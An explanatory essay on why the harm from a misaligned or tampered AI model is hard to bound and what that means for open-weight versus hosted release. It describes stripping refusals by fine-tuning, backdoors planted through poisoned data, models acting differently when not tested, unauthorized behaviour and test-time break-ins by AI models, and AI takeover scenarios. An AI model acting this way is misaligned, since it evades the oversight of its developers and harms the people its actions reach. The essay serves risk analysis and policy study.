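# Why the damage a corrupted AI could cause is hard to estimate, and what that means for releasing it

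## What a corrupted AI is and what a release decision involves

A corrupted AI is an AI system that acts on aims its developer did not intend. Large AI models are the programs behind chatbots and the software agents that write code and carry out tasks online. The companies that build these models have to decide who may use each new one and on what terms. They may keep it inside the company, run it on their servers for customers, or release it as files that anyone can download. The harm a corrupted model does depends a good deal on that choice, which the developer usually has to make before knowing whether the model is corrupted or could easily become so.

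Whether a model is corrupted depends on what its developer intended. A model that a criminal has altered to write fraudulent emails is corrupted even if it does exactly what the criminal wants, because its developer trained it to refuse. A model can become corrupted in two ways. It is *misaligned* if it learned aims or habits in training that differ from what the developer wanted. It is *tampered* if someone deliberately altered it, before or after release, to make it behave differently.

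### How a model becomes misaligned

Much of a model's training works by reward. The developer scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer intended.

In a harmless example of the mechanism, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them while training one version of ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy style accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other styles. OpenAI then switched off the personality and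 removed the faulty reward.

The goblin habit was harmless, but two details also apply to worse habits. The behaviour spread beyond the setting in which the company had rewarded it, and no test score fell to reveal the problem. A more serious case came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behaviour.

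### How people tamper with a model

The simplest form of tampering removes refusals. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a user who has a copy of the model can undo that by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further at a small part of the original cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are now publicly available.

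Fine-tuning can also give a copy of a model harmful skills that the original lacked or had only weakly. Casper's group describe text models trained for malicious tasks, and note that modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Hidden behaviour, or a backdoor, is harder to find. Someone plants examples in the training data that teach the model to act normally until a particular signal appears, so a tester who does not know the signal may see nothing wrong. Open models often go through several rounds of modification by people in different countries, any of whom could insert a backdoor.

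Some cases fall between the two definitions. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data, with good intentions, can accidentally weaken its refusals. The person meant to alter the model but did not want this change. The label matters little for estimating harm, since the safeguard is weaker either way.

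### Code, data and weights

A model has three main components. The source code is the set of instructions for building, training and running it. The training data is the text, images and other material it learned from. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves.

If a developer publishes only a model's code, anyone who wants the model still needs the data, chips and money to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing the weights gives others the trained model without that expense. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the most important component for governance.

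The debate did not always centre on weights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) listed source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as things a developer could be open about. He treated each as a separate choice and a matter of degree, and did not list weights. Today most models that people call "open source" are, strictly speaking, open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights but the training code and data stay private. Outsiders can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and without the data they have less chance of spotting what someone may have planted there.

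Licences do little to restore control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. A model's size is a better barrier. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the direct risk. But they add that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

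### The range of release options

A developer has several options between keeping a model private and publishing everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access. The table condenses these to six and lists the control the developer gives up on reaching each one.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Control the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | None towards outsiders |
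| Hosted application | Use the model through the developer's own app | Choice of who writes the requests |
| Hosted access for programmers (an API) | Build the model into their own products | A clear view of end users and purposes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a variant on the developer's servers | Sole say over the model's trained behaviour |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Filters, monitoring, account bans, compulsory updates, recall |
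| Open weights, code and data | Also rebuild the model, given the money | Sole possession of the method |

Under every form of hosted access, the developer can still update filters, watch for abuse, close accounts or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical line at making the weights public, because the developer then loses all of these powers. Hosted access does not guarantee safety, though. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

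A company can release different models with different levels of openness. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

The top row of the table also needs a decision, because a misaligned model can do damage while only its developer is running it, whereas a tampered model generally does damage through someone who wants to misuse it. In 2026, AI models breached other companies' systems during testing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions those breaches and reports that Anthropic, besides pausing the general release of new advanced models, would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario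 Amodei, wants the law to go further and require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### Why publishing weights is irreversible

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it also released, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two.

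Removing a released model's files from the main hosting sites helps somewhat, because casual users may not look further, but it does not delete copies that people have already saved. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out after release to be able to generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies kept circulating.

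A developer can therefore publish a closed model later but cannot close a published one, which gives waiting what economists call option value.

The problem also includes flaws that arise without tampering. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The goblin episode gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI could correct the habit for its users because it ran the models itself. If the weights had been public, existing copies would have kept the habit until each holder replaced them. The same framework does count uncorrected flaws among its accident risks, so the disagreement may be partly about how to classify the problem.

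### The parts of a harm estimate

To choose a level of access, a developer needs some idea of the harm. An estimate has four parts: which failures are possible, how likely each one is, how severe it would be, and how much of it would have happened anyway. That last part gives the marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. In symbols:

expected added harm = Σ (p − q) × s

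Here p is the probability of a given failure if the developer releases the model, q is its probability if the developer does not, s is the size of the loss, and Σ means adding up over all the failures on the list. (The formula assumes that the loss is equally large either way, which real cases need not respect.)

The estimated harm from a release can depend almost entirely on one small probability that nobody has a good way to measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release raises the chance of a $10 million fraud from 45 to 50 percent, which adds $0.5 million of expected harm. Suppose it also raises the chance of a $50 billion attack on a power grid from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which adds $50 million, a hundred times as much. If the true probability of the grid attack after release is 1 percent instead, it adds $450 million. The problem is worse when losses have a heavy tail, meaning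 that rare, enormous events make up much of the total.

The *expected value* in this example rose from about $50 million to about $450 million. The *worst case* stayed at roughly $50 billion, because it is an estimate of how bad things could plausibly get, regardless of how likely that is. Two people who agree on every number can therefore still disagree about release if one judges by the expected value and the other by the worst case.

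Each input has its own weakness. The list of failures includes only those the analysts thought of, and any other failure counts as zero in the sum. (One catalogue that Zhang cites, MIT's AI Risk Repository, holds more than 1,700 risks.) Probability and severity depend on far more than the model's abilities. Tse and colleagues also consider where people run the model, who might misuse it and how well society can absorb the damage, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. The probability q describes what would happen if the developer made the other choice, which nobody will observe.

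### Lower and upper bounds

Developers rely heavily on tests to estimate these numbers. A test readily gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but a release decision often requires an upper bound on the harm it could cause.

Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to break into a practice computer network. If it succeeds once, they know it can do so, but if it fails every time, they know much less. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of a thousand would fail all 100 trials about 74 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts with the same model has about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once.

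If all 100 attempts fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 percent. That limit applies only to the practice network they built, the instructions they wrote and the copy of the model they had. It does not apply to a copy that someone has fine-tuned for the job, or to a misaligned model that behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Testers can raise the lower bound on what the model can do by maliciously fine-tuning it themselves, but a better-equipped attacker may still get more out of the weights.

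David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Zhang notes, Anthropic admitted that even extensive evaluation had not let it confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, but it still released the model publicly.

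Firm upper bounds on the damage a corrupted AI could cause, where they exist, tend to come from outside the model. A developer who hosts a model can limit how many requests each account may send and which other systems the model can reach. If the developer publishes the weights, whoever downloads them controls those limits instead. The maximum damage is therefore least certain for the kind of release that the developer cannot reverse.

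### The developer's question

Proposals differ on how much access a developer should grant to a model whose possible harm has a known minimum but no known maximum. Some people would count only the harm a release adds, which is consistent with the US government's NTIA concluding in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Others hold that harm nobody can bound is itself a reason to withhold the model. A third group would base the decision on a worst-case test, in which the developer retrains its own model for harm before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of testing among its priorities. A fourth group would release the model in steps, to wider circles of users or in successively stronger versions, with a review before each step.

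## The view that only the harm a release adds should count

Suppose a developer publishes a model that can write a convincing scam email. Criminals already write such emails, and other programs help them. People who judge a release by its marginal risk would blame the developer only for the extra fraud the model causes. In the formula for expected added harm, they would look at p − q, while an alarmed critic might look at p alone. "Marginal" has its economic meaning here, the effect of one more unit, so a marginal risk can be very large.

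The argument for this view is that withholding a model doesn't prevent harm that would happen anyway, and it deprives people of the model's benefits. The rule is also stricter than it may sound, because if nothing else offers a dangerous capability, q is close to zero and nearly all the harm counts against the release.

### The six-step framework

The view took its present form in February 2024, when *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adapted a method from computer security to open-weight models. Its 25 authors came from universities, civil-society groups and companies, including Meta, which publishes such models.

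The analyst first names a threat and the people behind it, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. The second step is to establish how much of the harm already happens without open models, and the third is to list existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws. The analyst then asks, in the fourth step, what open models add. They may add little to scams, for example, if filters stop machine-written messages as readily as human-written ones. The fifth step is to judge how easily society could build new defences, perhaps with the same models, and the sixth is to write down the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

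Kapoor's group worked through two cases, which the table condenses.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexualised images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Risk without open models | Attackers have used automated search tools for years | Photo editing and face-swapping already exist; one bot produced over 100,000 images of women |
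| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| What open models add | Low: no known successful malicious use | Considerable: fine-tuned models depict specific people and demand little skill |
| Ease of new defences | Good: defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems | Poor: the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

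The method gave opposite answers in the two cases, so it does not always favor open release. Its conclusion about software flaws is now dated, however. That conclusion relied partly on there being no known misuse in early 2024, and by 2026 AI models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say that those six studies do not, on their own, establish an increase in risk, but they do not claim that the added risk is small.

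The framework has other limits, most of which they state. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot count dangers that nobody has thought of. It also excludes scenarios in which an AI system takes control, which leaves out much of the worry about misaligned models. Subtracting the baseline would not help much in those scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that they have no baseline in the ordinary sense, because the harm does not exist without the AI. In that case q is about zero, so the added harm is about equal to the total harm.

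### The NTIA's advice to monitor

The US government took up the same approach a few months later. President Biden had ordered a report on open-weight models in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) treats a risk as marginal only if it is greater than each of three others: the risk from comparable closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open-weight models already in circulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some attack is 2 percent with search engines alone, 3 percent once closed models exist and 3.5 percent with today's open models as well. A new open model that raises the chance to 4 percent adds two percentage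 points compared with search engines alone, but only half a point compared with today's open models.

The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Some later users of the idea have been less careful on this point.

The agency concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act, possibly by restricting weights, if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It opposed an immediate ban partly because a ban would cut off the research needed to learn whether one was necessary.

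NTIA acknowledged that if the government waited, the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous weights. To address this, the agency proposed monitoring the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time officials could study the closed model and prepare.

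By 2026 the time left to prepare looked short. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, and *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) placed it among the most capable models anywhere. In 2024 the NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet offered, but that reassurance is now out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently say the same of Claude Opus 4.6. Both developments make the advice to monitor more urgent, though neither refutes it. The NTIA had also said in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to respond to many of these risks.

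### From research method to company rule

Kapoor's group and the NTIA asked whether open weights add risk to a world that already has closed models and search engines. Companies have since used the idea to compare their own models with competitors' models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to risk relative to competitors' models, some only by implication.

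OpenAI's version allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to remain more protective than the rival, and to make the change only if it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind's rule was looser. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's third framework lets the company justify deployment by comparison with other companies, but does not specify how to weigh safety against innovation.

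Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk in general but doubt this use of it. A company would have to know how capable and how well protected its rival's model is, and companies struggle to establish even what their own models can do. Matching a rival can also raise the total harm. More people may get bad health advice if two poorly guarded chatbots are available instead of one, and an attacker may combine models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline being allowed to cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

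Open-weight developers have adopted the idea. In a framework from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues weigh openness against marginal risk at every stage. But they would treat open-weight models as a concern at a lower level of capability, because the developer will have few safeguards left after release.

### The July 2026 letter and the concentration of power

The fullest recent defence of open weights is an open letter from industry. About 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, published it on July 24, 2026, while Washington was debating restrictions on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and lists OpenAI as a later signer. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, including Google and Amazon. Anthropic did not sign and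 published its own position, in which it stressed misuse but denied ever having sought a ban.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that the risks of open weights are "real and distinct", that a developer loses control of weights once they are released, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that keeping models closed is dangerous too.

One reason it gives is that closed models can be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. In the formula, this raises q. The argument has some support, since the models behind the 2026 break-ins were closed. But outside evaluators caught GPT-4o's flattery with only hosted access, though a hidden backdoor would have been much harder for them to find.

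The letter also claims that wide inspection makes models safer, as it did for open-source software. Kapoor's group partly supports this, noting that some safety research requires the weights and that developers of closed models regularly retire the versions researchers are studying. But weights cannot be read for mistakes the way a programmer reads source code. Even when someone finds a flaw, each holder of an open model has to install the correction.

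The remaining argument is about the concentration of power. According to the letter, if a few companies control the leading models, each becomes a single point of failure, competition weakens, and very few companies control a critical technology. Kapoor's group describe two mechanisms. First, the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for every business and person who depends on it. Second, when many products run on one model, they share its faults. The group compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in Intel and ARM-based processors that created security risks on a vast scale because so many machines used those chips. A misaligned model used in thousands of products could do damage in the same way.

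This is a serious argument, and a release assessment that covers only misuse will miss it. The harm of concentration comes from withholding a model, so it should be subtracted from the harm of releasing one, which could in principle make a release's added harm negative. Nobody has shown how large the harm of concentration is. Kapoor's group describe the economic benefits of openness as largely undocumented, and the letter gives no figures.

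Open weights may not spread power very far, either. NTIA observes that a single popular open model could create the same dependence as a closed one. Kapoor's group doubt that open models would make the markets for computing and specialised chips less concentrated. Several signatories, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, do business in those markets and stand to gain if more organisations run their own models. Their arguments still deserve consideration, but the number of signatories is weak evidence that open weights are safe.

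### Why holders distrust a speculative worst case

People who hold this view object to restricting a model based on the worst thing someone can imagine it doing. Open language models, for example, can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and in the worst case someone could use it to start one. Kapoor's group reply that the same information is on the internet. NTIA adds that information may not be the main obstacle, since making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A pandemic would be just as terrible if the developer withheld the model, so its severity is a reason to withhold only if someone shows that release makes a pandemic more likely.

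Supporters of this view also worry that a restriction immediately stops outside researchers from studying the model and small firms from building on it, and that it may push investment to countries with looser rules. They add that people can always imagine a worse outcome, so a government that restricted models because of worst cases alone could restrict almost any of them.

The letter's weak point is its standard of proof, because it asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That might be reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can respond to the first demonstration. Once weights are published, the developer can't recall them. The NTIA handled this better in 2024, when it told the government to track unlikely risks too and to agree on warning signs and responses beforehand. In its version of the view, the NTIA asks for evidence that a release would add harm,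 and that evidence can come from tests or from closed models before anyone is hurt.

### Whether small additions compound

Critics of the marginal-risk view point out that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10 percent, the total grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own release raised the risk only slightly. The increases also get larger, because each is 10 percent of a larger total. The tenth adds almost 24 percent of the original risk.

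*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of comparison. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release. Developers have been inconsistent about which they use. OpenAI used a post-AI baseline when it compared gpt-oss with existing models, a comparison that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls a moving target.

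A simple reply is to measure every release against the same starting point. Against that baseline, risk has already more than doubled before the tenth release, which is not a minor increase. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed standards are consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Defenders of the moving baseline have a better reply, which is that the tenth developer did not cause the first nine releases and cannot undo them. Withholding its own model would only lower the total risk from 2.6 times the original level to 2.4 times. On this view, governments should manage the total risk, since they can watch all the releases together.

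That is sound advice for a developer whose choice doesn't affect what others do, but developers watch one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies allow for the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an example about building AI rather than releasing it. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of creating a system that could kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of having made it safe by then. The overall chance of disaster is about 89 percent. With only two developers it would be about 86 percent, so each of the three can say that it adds less than three percentage points. If all three stopped, they would remove the entire 89 percent risk. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a rule that works for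 one developer deciding alone can fail for an industry or a government.

### Whether anyone can know the baseline

A second objection is that q is as hard to estimate as p. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which generally favours marginal risk, notes that it is unclear whether the baseline includes current AI systems, whether those include the company's own, and whether to allow for models that competitors are about to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still use different baselines. Even if they agreed on a definition, they would still have to estimate something they cannot observe.

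Past events can help in estimating the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts with this estimate, basing it on how often similar events have happened, case studies, incident reports, and specialists' reviews of each scenario. This should work tolerably well for fraud and common cyberattacks, which happen often enough to measure their frequency.

Williams and colleagues give another answer, that a comparison can be informative even when the absolute risk is unknown. Suppose attackers break into a practice power-grid network 10 percent of the time without a model and 20 percent of the time with it, and an unknown share k of such break-ins would lead to a real blackout. Then the risk of a blackout is q = 0.1k without the model and p = 0.2k with it, so the model doubles the risk whatever k is.

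However, the comparison does not give the amount of added risk, which is p − q, or 0.1k. If k is 1 percent, the model adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a blackout per attempt. If k is 50 percent, it adds five points. A release decision depends on that amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Records can narrow k down for common crimes, but for an attack that has rarely or never happened, a developer can know that its model doubles the risk and still not know whether that is a reason to withhold it.

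## The view that harm nobody can bound is a reason to withhold

Some people think that being unable to measure a model's added risk is itself a reason to keep its weights private, at least until someone can establish an upper bound on the damage it could cause. Supporters of the marginal-risk view would want more evidence before restricting such a model.

This view is a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from an action that might do grave harm even if nobody has proved that it will. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show before publishing a model that it will not cause a catastrophe. Kapoor's group instead put the burden on critics of a release, asking them to show that it adds harm.

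### The case for withholding

The argument starts with the size of the possible loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, a 0.2 percent chance of causing $10 billion and a 0.04 percent chance of causing $100 billion. Each disaster is ten times as large as the one before but a fifth as likely, so its contribution to the expected harm doubles, from $10 million to $20 million to $40 million. An analyst who stops at the $10 billion disaster gets $30 million of expected harm, and one who includes the $100 billion disaster gets $70 million. If the pattern continues, the estimate depends mostly on the largest disaster the analyst is willing to include.

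The case for withholding also rests on the fact that nobody can undo a publication, whereas withholding a safe model by mistake only delays its benefits. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the international scientific report on AI safety, adds in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024) that fine-tuning may later bring out dangerous abilities that nobody had noticed, so a developer may learn the most about a model's dangers when it is too late to act on them.

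The last argument for withholding is that many of the people at risk never consented to it. People who buy a risky product choose to use it, but most victims of a pandemic that a published model helped to start would never have used the model or had any say in its release. Bengio compares AI developers with fossil fuel companies and with the drug companies behind thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, because in each case companies profit from a risk that falls on other people. He thinks it is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy that elected governments, rather than chief executives, should decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

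One objection to arguments from vast losses is that they seem to justify action even when the probability of the loss is absurdly small. This is the usual complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that infinite stakes make it rational to believe in God. Bengio replies that the probabilities here are not tiny, and cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing harm on the scale of human extinction. That estimate is a good reason to take the danger of AI seriously, but a weaker reason to withhold any particular model, because it covers everything that all developers might ever build, and one release's share of the risk could be thousands of times smaller.

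### The virus analogy

Bengio asks readers to imagine having the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus and to consider whether it would be best to publish it. He writes that anyone who finds the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the code and weights of very advanced AI.

Critics of the analogy reply that scientists do publish such things. The US National Institutes of Health makes the smallpox genome available to anyone. Some scientists consider that a dangerous mistake and others defend it for the research it allows, so the example does not settle the matter by common sense in the way Bengio hoped. Someone who wants to keep weights private has to show either that they are more dangerous than the smallpox genome or that publishing the genome was wrong.

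As the NTIA pointed out, making a weapon takes more than information, so governments can leave a genome public and control the materials. A capable model may supply some of the skill that a genome does not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model might save even experts substantial time on work relevant to biological weapons. It also notes that the need for hands-on laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of getting materials remain obstacles to making a weapon, and that their importance is hard to measure. So releasing a model is probably worse than publishing a genome in this respect, but by an unknown amount.

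In 2024 Bengio thought open release might well be doing more good than harm to safety, because academics could study the models and the models were apparently not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* he says that his research group uses open-weight models and that open weights also help to share power. He objects to open release only once a model has dangerous capabilities, because nobody can then keep it from people who want to misuse it.

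### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterward, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the harm that would result if developers published the weights of models that could give amateurs that kind of help with biological weapons.

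Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody published such weights and closed models had good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He guesses that open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or a contribution from pandemics worse than COVID-19. He expects a heavy tail, partly because one widely reported attack might inspire others. He is most unsure about how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent.

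One reader compared the figure of 100,000 extra deaths with the historical death rate from epidemics. Since 1900, epidemics have killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year, which would be about 2.4 million people at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths would raise that number by roughly 4 percent. The reader could not say whether the figure was too high or too low.

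Greenblatt then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range that allows for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1 to 1 percent more than hosting the same model would, and he doubts that it could. If the calculation ended there, it would favour withholding.

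Greenblatt is more worried about far more powerful AI systems taking control from humans. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30 percent. Averaging over possible outcomes, he expects AI to kill perhaps a fifth of humanity, including in ways other than a takeover. He thinks open weights help reduce the danger of a takeover because researchers outside the companies can retrain an open model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine what happens inside it as it works. The public also sees what AI can do and may take the risks more seriously.

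Even a small benefit of this kind could outweigh the deaths. A fifth of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion, so a release that lowered the danger by one part in 16,000 would save as many lives in expectation as it took in a year. Greenblatt concludes that the benefit probably does outweigh the deaths. He would not campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he thinks people who are mainly worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against them.

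The estimate of deaths is at least based on a past pandemic and a stated guess about its frequency, but nobody has measured how much one more open model lowers the risk of a takeover. Greenblatt says he has not fully justified that half of the comparison, and he concedes that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Bengio proposes similar access, in which trusted researchers would study a model under technical controls that stop them from taking it away. A developer that offered such access would keep much of the research benefit and avoid most of the deaths.

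Even so, the estimate shows a gap in the case for withholding, which rests on the assumption that wrongly withholding a model only delays some benefits. If withholding makes a takeover more likely, or leaves a few companies with enormous power, nobody can bound the harm of withholding either.

Greenblatt thinks open release will probably do net harm once models can copy themselves and keep running without human help, or can speed up progress in AI methods by about 50%. He also expects the biological risks to become much worse once models can greatly speed up research into new weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Because doubling the pace is a higher threshold than Greenblatt's, the finding doesn't settle whether Mythos had already passed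 his.

### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of its skill at breaking into computers. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human guidance. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's last public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

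Instead, Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Graham expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within six to 18 months, so the decision gave defenders a head start on attackers. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

This decision was less precautionary than it may appear. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasts it with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early text model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI did not know what effects GPT-2 would have, whereas Anthropic had demonstrated a specific danger. Anthropic also states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and that catastrophic risks remained low. A supporter of the marginal-risk view could have reached the same decision from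 the same evidence, since no public model could do what Mythos Preview did.

According to the document, Anthropic was still uncertain about the upper limit of Mythos Preview's abilities. The model scored so well on many of the company's most objective tests that they could no longer measure that limit, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and reports from its own staff. Late in the process, Anthropic found oversights that might have led it to underestimate the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

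Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. Gizmodo carried the view that emphasizing a model's dangers is also a way to advertise its power. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so Anthropic gave up less than it appeared to from the headlines. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits, and other companies can check the flaws in their own software.

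### The release, suspension and return of Fable 5

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Fable has the same underlying capabilities as the restricted Mythos 5 but more filters. Testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

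Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any company at present. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop any that succeeded. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate. These measures all depend on Anthropic hosting the model.

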